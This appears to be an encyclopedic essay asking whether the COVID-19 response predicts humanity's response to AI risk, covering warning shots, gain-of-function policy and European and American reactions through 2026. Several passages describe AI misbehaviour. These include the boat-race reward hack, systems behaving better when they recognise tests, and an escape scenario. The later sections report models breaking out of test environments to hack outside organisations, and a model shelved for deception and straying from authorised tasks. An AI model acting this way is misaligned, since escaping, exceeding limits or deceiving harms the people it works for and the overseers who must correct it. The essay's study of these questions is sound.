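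Agreement that the virus was a serious threat also came late. In March 2020, people were still dismissing it as "just like the flu", and anyone who wanted to act early risked looking hysterical. Krakovna expects the same with AI, where people who dismiss the risk are already seen as prudent sceptics. People may also stop counting each new advance as "real AI" once they get used to it, so agreement might never come in time. Krakovna concludes that without more competent institutions, a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one.

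South Korea is a counterexample, because it changed its testing rules after MERS and the new rules worked well in 2020. Institutions can therefore learn from a smaller disaster, though the clearest case is a country that had suffered the disaster itself. In a later comment on the post, Krakovna noted that governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, and saw some hope in this that they improve with practice, at least against threats similar to ones they have already faced. Krakovna also gave examples of governments ignoring lessons, such as Britain delaying a lockdown against the Alpha variant for fear of "cancelling Christmas", and several countries banning travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading inside their borders.

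Another reader objected that the pandemic looked more like a fast takeoff, because a virus that had been irrelevant to most people suddenly changed everything. In a slow takeoff, the reader argued, AI would already be doing much of the world's work, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna partly agreed, and suggested treating what governments did in 2020 as the better guide to an AI takeoff lasting months, and how prepared they were beforehand as the better guide to one lasting years. This division is sensible, but it doesn't support optimism, because governments' failure to act on advice in the decade before 2020 was among the clearest failures. Krakovna also doubted that obvious effects would cause alarm, because even if every home had a robot, some people would reason that their own had never tried to take over the world.

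### Rohin Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, agreed that the response to COVID-19 could have been better but doubted that it was a good guide to how people would respond to AI risk. One reason was that the pandemic created unfamiliar problems. In a local epidemic, a country that runs short of masks can buy them from a country without the disease, but this fails when every country has it. Shah expected the causes of misalignment, by contrast, to stay much the same as AI systems became more powerful, even as the effects got worse. Researchers could then find the causes in weak systems and fix them before building strong ones.

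Critics replied that many of the worst failures of 2020 involved simple, familiar problems, such as the FDA's obstruction of testing, and Shah accepted this. The claim about misalignment is harder to judge, because it depends on how broadly one describes a cause. In one well-known case, researchers trained an AI system on the score in a boat-racing game, and the boat went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. If the problem was a quirk of that game, researchers learn almost nothing about stronger systems by solving it, but if the problem was that AI systems sometimes do harmful things, solving it means solving all of alignment. Shah and a critic discussed this and could not see how to settle it.

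An intermediate view accepts part of each extreme. The boat exploited a gap between what its makers rewarded and what they wanted, and the same kind of gap can appear in AI systems of any size, as Shah's view predicts. But the researchers could see the boat going in circles. A much more capable system might exploit gaps that its makers cannot see, and a method tested only on visible failures may not work on those.

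Shah's second reason was time. Most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. At one doubling every three or four days, infections could multiply more than 30,000-fold in that time. In a takeoff that doubles world output in four years, output would grow by about 3 percent in two months. AI could improve faster than the economy grows, but even if the computing power behind the largest models doubled every 3.4 months, a rate *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses for one of its projections, it would grow by only about half in two months. A two-month delay might therefore matter little with AI, even though it was disastrous with the virus.

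However, those two months began when a deadly disease was already filling hospitals in Wuhan. Shah acknowledged that AI might never produce a crisis that forces quick decisions. If it doesn't, the relevant delay is the decade before 2020, when governments had time to prepare and did little.

Shah also pointed out that alignment aims to prevent a disaster, not to limit one already under way. On that view, the fair comparison is with what governments could have done before COVID-19 appeared, given what they knew then. Shah did not know whether worthwhile measures had existed, but they had, so this objection strengthens the case for pessimism. The extra spending that a commission proposed in 2016 would have paid for itself by preventing 7.5 percent of the losses the commission expected from pandemics.

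### Whether people would react in time

Shah also argued, without fully believing it, that anyone predicting AI outcomes purely from the record should expect a bad but limited disaster, not extinction, because humanity kept COVID-19 deaths to a fraction of what they could have been. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, an essay that looks back on the whole pandemic, similarly advises people to expect the median outcome of a crisis and largely ignore the best and worst ones.

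A commenter on that essay asked what happens if humanity dies in the median outcome. If there is a 48 percent chance of a good world with partly aligned AI, a 49 percent chance of a bad one, and a 1 percent chance that everyone dies, the median outcome is survivable. But if the chance that AI kills everyone, or worse, is 97 percent, the median outcome is extinction. Past crises cannot show which of these is closer to the truth, because nobody would be left to record one that humanity did not survive.

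The pandemic killed fewer people than it could have, which *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* attributes to a strong but short-lived reaction to visible danger. It calls this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to". The reaction brought cases down, but then people relaxed and cases rose again.

People could adjust their response to COVID-19 because they could read about new cases and deaths every day. It also helped that staying at home protected the person who did it, as one commenter on the essay observed. Neither condition clearly holds for AI. A misaligned system might give no sign of trouble until it was too late to act, and a company that stops building AI loses business to its rivals. Another commenter thought that bans passed in a panic would last several years at most, because researchers would keep finding ways to get more from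 existing computers. The essay warns that the effect won't help with dangers that require planning ahead. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that even a serious AI disaster would bring a useful response.

Partial measures also helped against COVID-19, because preventing half the infections prevents roughly half the deaths. The same is true of some harms from AI, such as fraud. But if precautions narrowly fail to stop people from permanently losing control of a powerful system, the outcome may be as bad as if there had been no precautions.

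### What differences between countries imply

Taiwan and New Zealand did far better than most countries in 2020, which suggests failure was not inevitable. People argued about this in the comments on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano's reply to a very pessimistic essay by Yudkowsky. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that the world might well respond to AI in a totally unproductive way, even if everyone accepted the risk was real.

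One commenter thought there was also a decent chance of a fairly productive response to AI risk, and estimated that a good early response to COVID-19 was only one to two standard deviations better than a typical one. On a bell curve, that would put the good performers in the top 2 to 16 percent, or about 4 to 31 of the world's 195 countries. The commenter attributed their success to experience with SARS, trust, technology, a government able to do many things at once, and the luck of having someone with good ideas near the top when politicians panicked. The commenter thought a well-placed adviser could make even an American president's response to AI moderately sane.

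The other side answered that AI is a harder problem, and that whatever helped in 2020 may not be available. Parts of Asia had lived through SARS before COVID-19, but no country has lived through an AI catastrophe. Good advice also isn't always enough. In September 2020, ministers rejected advice to impose a short lockdown in England.

New Zealand could protect its own people whatever other governments did, but if a dangerous AI system built in one country could harm everyone, the outcome may depend on the most careless government or company. Suppose three countries can build such systems, and each has an 80 percent chance of controlling them well. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. A treaty could improve these odds by making the careful countries' rules binding on the others. Imitation could also help, since governments copied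 one another throughout the pandemic and might copy a good policy as readily as a bad one.

In his regular posts on COVID-19, Zvi Mowshowitz blamed America's failures on "civilizational inadequacy." A commenter objected that human civilization exists in every country, so it cannot explain why one country did so much worse than another. Someone replied that Mowshowitz meant a particular civilization. That answers the objection, but a diagnosis of America alone cannot support a forecast about humanity.

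A commenter on *People find it far easier to forgive others for being wrong* tries to widen the claim again by treating Europe as a test of what more ordinary Western governments would have done. Even Germany, which people were praising in 2020, already had more than 9,000 deaths among 83 million people, or over 100 per million, despite heavy economic losses. Japan had fewer than 1,000 deaths in a larger population. So the failure to prepare was broadly Western but not universal. For AI, the American record deserves more weight than it would get in a world average, because many leading AI companies are American and the American government has the most direct power over them.

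### Which successes carry over

Operation Warp Speed is the obvious model for people who hope governments could address AI risk by spending money. It worked partly because the government could contract for authorised doses and trials could show whether a vaccine prevented disease.

Nobody could yet write such a contract for an aligned AI system. Researchers can test how a system behaves today, but they have no agreed test for how a more capable one will behave when it has real power, and a system that recognises a test may behave better during it. Vaccine researchers can also learn from the volunteers who fall ill during a trial, but a comparable trial of a superintelligence would be unsafe because a misaligned one could harm the whole world.

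Some parts of AI safety do resemble products. A government could pay for better protection against the theft of AI models, tools that detect known kinds of deception, or equipment that verifies whether a country is keeping an agreement. In each case it could specify the result and let several suppliers compete. In 2023 Britain set up a taskforce on advanced AI that explicitly borrowed from its Vaccine Taskforce. It hired technical experts quickly and later became a permanent institute. The institute mainly tests other people's models, which is valuable but more like running vaccine trials than making vaccines.

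Working faster is also less certain to help with AI risk than it was with the virus. A faster vaccine always helped, because the people making vaccines were not the people spreading the disease. With AI, the same companies often do both the safety research and the work that creates the danger, and some discoveries serve both purposes. Extra money makes the world safer only if it speeds up safety research more than it speeds up AI development.

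The FDA's caution over vaccines cost lives, but many people who worry about AI would welcome a regulator that refused to let companies release powerful systems without strong evidence of safety. Shah thought the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff was below 80 percent, and probably below 50 percent, simply because people could agree not to build powerful AI if alignment proved impossible. Societies that delayed vaccines, effectively banned challenge trials and closed schools for months can clearly stop things. However, the FDA could block a vaccine because Congress had given it that power decades earlier. A government that wants to stop an AI system needs similar powers before the emergency, and it has to use them against companies that expect to earn a lot of money.

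### How far the evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these considerations. Suppose someone thought before the pandemic that there was a 50 percent chance the world would mishandle AI. They also think a bad response to COVID-19 had a probability of 0.9 in a world that will mishandle AI, and 0.6 in a world that will not, since even a society that is good at governing technology might be bad at epidemics. After seeing the bad response, their belief should be

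(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60 percent.

The poor pandemic response is only modest evidence that the response to AI risk will also be poor, because a poor pandemic response was likely whether or not the world would handle AI risk well. The table shows how the answer changes with other starting assumptions.

| Probability of what happened if the world will mishandle AI | Probability if it will not | Belief that starts at 20 percent | Belief that starts at 50 percent | Belief that starts at 80 percent |
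|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 43 percent | 75 percent | 92 percent |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 27 percent | 60 percent | 86 percent |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 22 percent | 53 percent | 82 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 17 percent | 45 percent | 77 percent |

Governments' failure to follow a decade of advice on preparedness fits the top two rows best, because reducing AI risk also requires them to pay now to prevent a harm that may come later. Slow approval of vaccines might belong in the bottom row, where the evidence slightly favours optimism, because a society with very cautious regulators may also be more willing to restrain AI companies.

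Applying the rule to each failure separately would be a mistake, because the pandemic failures often involved the same few agencies and most of them repeat information that the first ones gave. Treating ten failures as independent, each as informative as the one in the worked example, would raise a 50 percent belief to 98 percent. Successes also count as evidence. If rapid vaccine development had a probability of 0.5 in a world that will mishandle AI and 0.7 in one that will not, adding it to the worked example lowers the result from 60 percent to about 52 percent.

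People who already expected institutions to fail had even less reason to change their minds. Krakovna, who found the response to COVID-19 only mildly surprising, called it a "minor update" to an existing view of AI risk.

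## Whether an AI disaster short of catastrophe would move governments to act

Many people who doubt that governments will prepare for AI still hope that a warning shot, a harmful event short of the worst case that shows the danger is real, would prompt them to act. COVID-19 killed millions of people without threatening humanity's survival, so what governments did afterwards to prevent something worse is some evidence of how they would respond to an AI disaster.

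### Soares's argument

In early 2021 Nate Soares advised effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. One test was whether governments would ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous, for instance to learn how it might evolve. Some people think such research caused COVID-19. Even if it did not, an accident with an altered virus could start another pandemic.

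In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Soares argued that a ban on gain-of-function research should be easy compared with restricting AI. Governments often fund the research themselves, few scientists are keen to do it, and a pandemic had just cost trillions of dollars. With AI, companies expect enormous profits from pressing ahead, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet he reported that people trying to improve pandemic policy had achieved "approximately nothing". He concluded that anyone who expects governments to behave better after an AI warning shot must explain why sensible advisers would have far more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

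One commenter replied that most officials believed the virus had come from animals, so they did not see the pandemic as a warning about laboratories. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, answered that governments were also neglecting vaccine development, which helps wherever a virus comes from. Congress had dropped about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from one of President Biden's bills.

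An AI disaster would serve as a warning shot only if people agreed on what it meant. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes this point by quoting Gwern Branwen's remark that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Branwen was writing about the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, which some people found alarming and others considered a minor bug. After a more serious incident, people might blame a reckless chief executive and draw no lesson about AI in general.

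### What has happened to dangerous virus research

American policy on gain-of-function research has changed several times, both before and after the pandemic.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Experiments on bird flu cause an uproar |
| 2014 | The Obama administration pauses funding for such work on flu, SARS and MERS |
| 2017 | A system for reviewing individual projects replaces the pause |
| 2021 | A Senate bill for a stricter, permanent ban on funding stalls |
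| 5 May 2025 | President Trump orders a halt to funding and a new policy within 120 days |
| September 2025 | The White House misses its deadline |
| 28 July 2026 | The government publishes the policy |

The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that the order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), came one day before stricter rules from 2024 were due to take effect and required officials to revise or replace them. Reason (2025) quoted a critic who saw no practical reason for missing the September deadline. The new policy appeared almost eleven months after that deadline.

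The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade immunity and recreating an extinct one. The ban covers every pathogen, whereas earlier rules applied to a limited list. An independent board must first review any project that might fall under the ban. Scientists who fail to report banned work can lose their federal funding for up to five years.

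This weakens Soares's argument, because the American government has done much of what he thought it could not do. When he published the essay in October 2022, a reader asked whether new restrictions within a year would change his mind. The order came more than two and a half years after the essay, which is slow but suggests that he judged the effort too early.

The policy is still far from the global ban he had in mind. According to a footnote, only a new law can stop all such research in the United States, and the policy merely encourages laboratories without federal money to follow similar rules. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in the rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic of such research, writes in *Caring, the problem within* that the problem took 13 years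 to solve and that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not followed.

The American government stopped funding risky virus research, which was the easiest way to restrict it. It could not restrain AI companies this way, because they raise most of their money privately. It would need a law, and Congress has not passed one even for risky virus research.

The change came through a Trump executive order, which Wain-Hobson calls "a most unexpected quarter". The administration blames a laboratory for COVID-19, while many scientists think the evidence favours an animal origin. The pandemic therefore led to this change only after people with a particular view of its origin had won an election, which should worry people who hope a disaster will lead to good policy.

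Even some scientists who wanted tighter rules on high-risk pathogen research dislike the new ones. *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. About half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. They will stay suspended until agencies have written detailed rules and set up the review system. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer laboratories and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

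Soares had considered the reply that AI might need only modest and imprecise help from governments, and said he did not understand it. If the reply is right, a clumsy law would be enough. But a rule that stops tuberculosis projects while leaving private laboratories alone shows how an imprecise ban can block work it was not meant to block and miss work it was meant to cover.

### Cases in which governments did act

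Soares also posted *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a critic listed dangers that governments had taken seriously. Governments reacted strongly to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and prepared for the Y2K bug before it did any harm. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American Nunn-Lugar programme helped secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. The critic thought governments are more likely to act when a threat could hurt the decision-makers personally, when the harm is sudden and when a response is already available.

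Bensinger replied that AI is much harder than any of these. He thought people could rely on governments to handle it only if there were clear signs that outside advisers could get at least one government to perform better than any government ever has. COVID-19 was a rare chance to look for such signs, and he saw none. He still thought it worth trying to improve government policy, but wanted plans that would still work if governments failed.

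The examples mostly support him on incentives. Few people profited from the Y2K bug, and no powerful industry wanted loosely guarded warheads. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, recalled that Anders Sandberg had found that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons were of limited use in modern warfare, and manufacturers could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer.

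Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because many governments had good reasons to want them and yet few have built them. Limiting their spread took more effort than banning gain-of-function research would, so governments can evidently fail at an easier task and still succeed at a harder one. But both superpowers wanted to keep the bomb from spreading, and they could pressure smaller countries that depended on them for protection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Bensinger quoted, pointed out another difference. AI might make its owners steadily richer until, at some unpredictable point, it destroys them, whereas bombs do not produce "streams of gold" that grow until they ignite the atmosphere.

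Starting in 1939, physicists persuaded Western governments that an atomic bomb was possible, and those governments raced to build one. A frightening demonstration of AI might likewise convince governments mainly that they need more of it.

### How hard anyone had tried

Soares called the effort to change pandemic policy valiant, but when readers asked what it had consisted of, nobody in the discussion produced a list of campaigns. One person who knew about the lost $30 billion blamed a lack of public support, which few people had tried to build. Another noted that campaigners in other fields expect to spend six to ten years on a major law, and by that measure a verdict after less than two years was premature.

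Someone who worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic had the opposite experience to Soares, finding that influencing policy was "easy and impactful and neglected". Their only disappointment was that more people were not doing it. The account is hard to weigh because people tend to remember the advice that officials took. Britain's record since then is mixed, with a new pandemic strategy but no independent watchdog.

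Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that governments are large and uneven, so they can be competent at one thing and hopeless at another, and that the pandemic is a single example. He thought this left perhaps a 10 percent chance that governments would behave sanely on AI. A critic answered that failure at an easy task is still evidence that a government can't do a hard one. Both are right, but the evidence supports a much weaker conclusion than the claim that policy cannot help.

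### Whether companies would respond

Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah objected that Soares had assumed a warning shot could only work through governments. They hoped it would change the behaviour of AI companies, some of which already took the risk seriously. It might lead to more alignment work, or make a company willing to adopt precautions it had considered too expensive.

Two participants put numbers on the chance that a warning shot would make the difference. Thomas Larsen thought that one had less than a 10 percent chance of happening. He gave an 80 percent chance that it would lead people to put more resources into alignment and be more careful about building stronger systems, and a 70 percent chance that this would be enough. The total is at most

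0.10 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 5.6 percent.

Eli Lifland considered a warning shot likely, at 75 percent. He gave a 50 percent chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, a 35 percent chance that they would have enough influence to carry it out, and a 5 percent chance that the plan would then turn a coming disaster into a good outcome:

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.66 percent.

Both described these as rough guesses. If a warning shot has since happened, Larsen's estimate rises to 56 percent but Lifland's only to about 0.9 percent. They disagree most about the last step, whether extra effort would solve the problem, and the pandemic provides little evidence about that.

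### Having a plan ready

Lifland's estimate depends partly on whether anyone has prepared. Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech discussed such preparation in *Hinges and crises* (2022), published six months before Soares's essay. They argue that a crisis can make policies possible that nobody would have considered a few months earlier. In 2020, Western countries closed their borders and sent money to much of the population without conditions. But these openings are brief, and people can use them only if they already have a written proposal, a team of experts who can advise, and contacts in government.

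Kulveit and Leech thought that people concerned with the long-term future were good at projects that take years, such as writing books and building research fields, but poor at acting within days or weeks. They proposed an emergency team that could respond quickly. They also thought the lessons of COVID-19 apply best to an AI crisis that unfolds over weeks or years, in which the danger is at least partly visible, governments have a role and the public is involved. The lessons apply badly, in their view, if an AI system escapes from its developers and becomes overwhelmingly powerful within hours. One commenter thought the second kind of crisis was more likely and described a scenario in which researchers notice nothing unusual until it is too late.

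In an emergency, governments use ideas that somebody has ready, which are not necessarily the best ones. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* therefore recommends using existing evidence to convince people of the risk beforehand, because they will recognise a disaster as a warning only if they already understand what it means.

### Europe's response to the agents that escaped

Kulveit, replying to a comment, imagined an AI cybersecurity system causing a major disaster and the world reacting. A much milder version happened in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*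 (2026).

The European Commission gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic on 2 August. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that by mid-October the Commission's AI Office had asked both companies about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. They could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

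Officials took the matter seriously even though the breaches were far less harmful than an epidemic, and legislators had passed the relevant law before the emergency. This differs from the early dismissal seen in the pandemic. The pace was more like that of the pandemic response. About three months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and public confirmation of the Commission's questions, and a formal investigation would start five or six months after the disclosure.

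The AI Act may also not cover the two breaches, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but lawyers have disputed this, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The FDA had a similar problem in 2020, when it judged home COVID-19 tests by rules meant for diagnosis. If the exemption covers the breaches, the law European officials prepared for dangerous products will not apply to dangerous experiments like these.

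### A shelved model and a change of tone in Washington

OpenAI's conduct that autumn is the best evidence for Hubinger and Shah's view. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

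In early 2020 most governments waited until the harm was obvious, whereas OpenAI gave up a release before the public had used the model, despite fierce competition. It is unclear whether the July breach influenced the decision. The company also applied its own standards, which it could relax, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode shows that a safety test can stop a particular product, but it is little evidence of whether a company would accept a long delay.

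The American government followed the pandemic pattern more closely at first. On 14 September President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Less than three weeks later, the Washington Examiner reported, he announced a task force on superintelligence under the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

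Trump's tone therefore changed quickly, even without mass deaths, but his policy changed much less. In March 2020 governments that had played down the virus ordered lockdowns within weeks, whereas the task force placed no new limits on AI companies. His condition about China also fits the lesson some commenters drew from the atomic bomb, that a government impressed by a technology's power may care most about getting it first.

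### Britain's call for an international compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said he feared a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 that would cover human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

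Burnham, as head of government, has warned of the danger from AI before it has caused a catastrophe, which is the opposite of dismissing a threat early on. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, whereas Britain gave its committee on major emergencies to a less senior minister.

A parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI law in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, Business Quarter reported. That order is less encouraging, because countries can wait a long time for an international agreement, as they have for the Pandemic Agreement. Britain will hold the G20 presidency for one year, so unless the AI talks go much faster than the pandemic talks, other governments will have to finish them.
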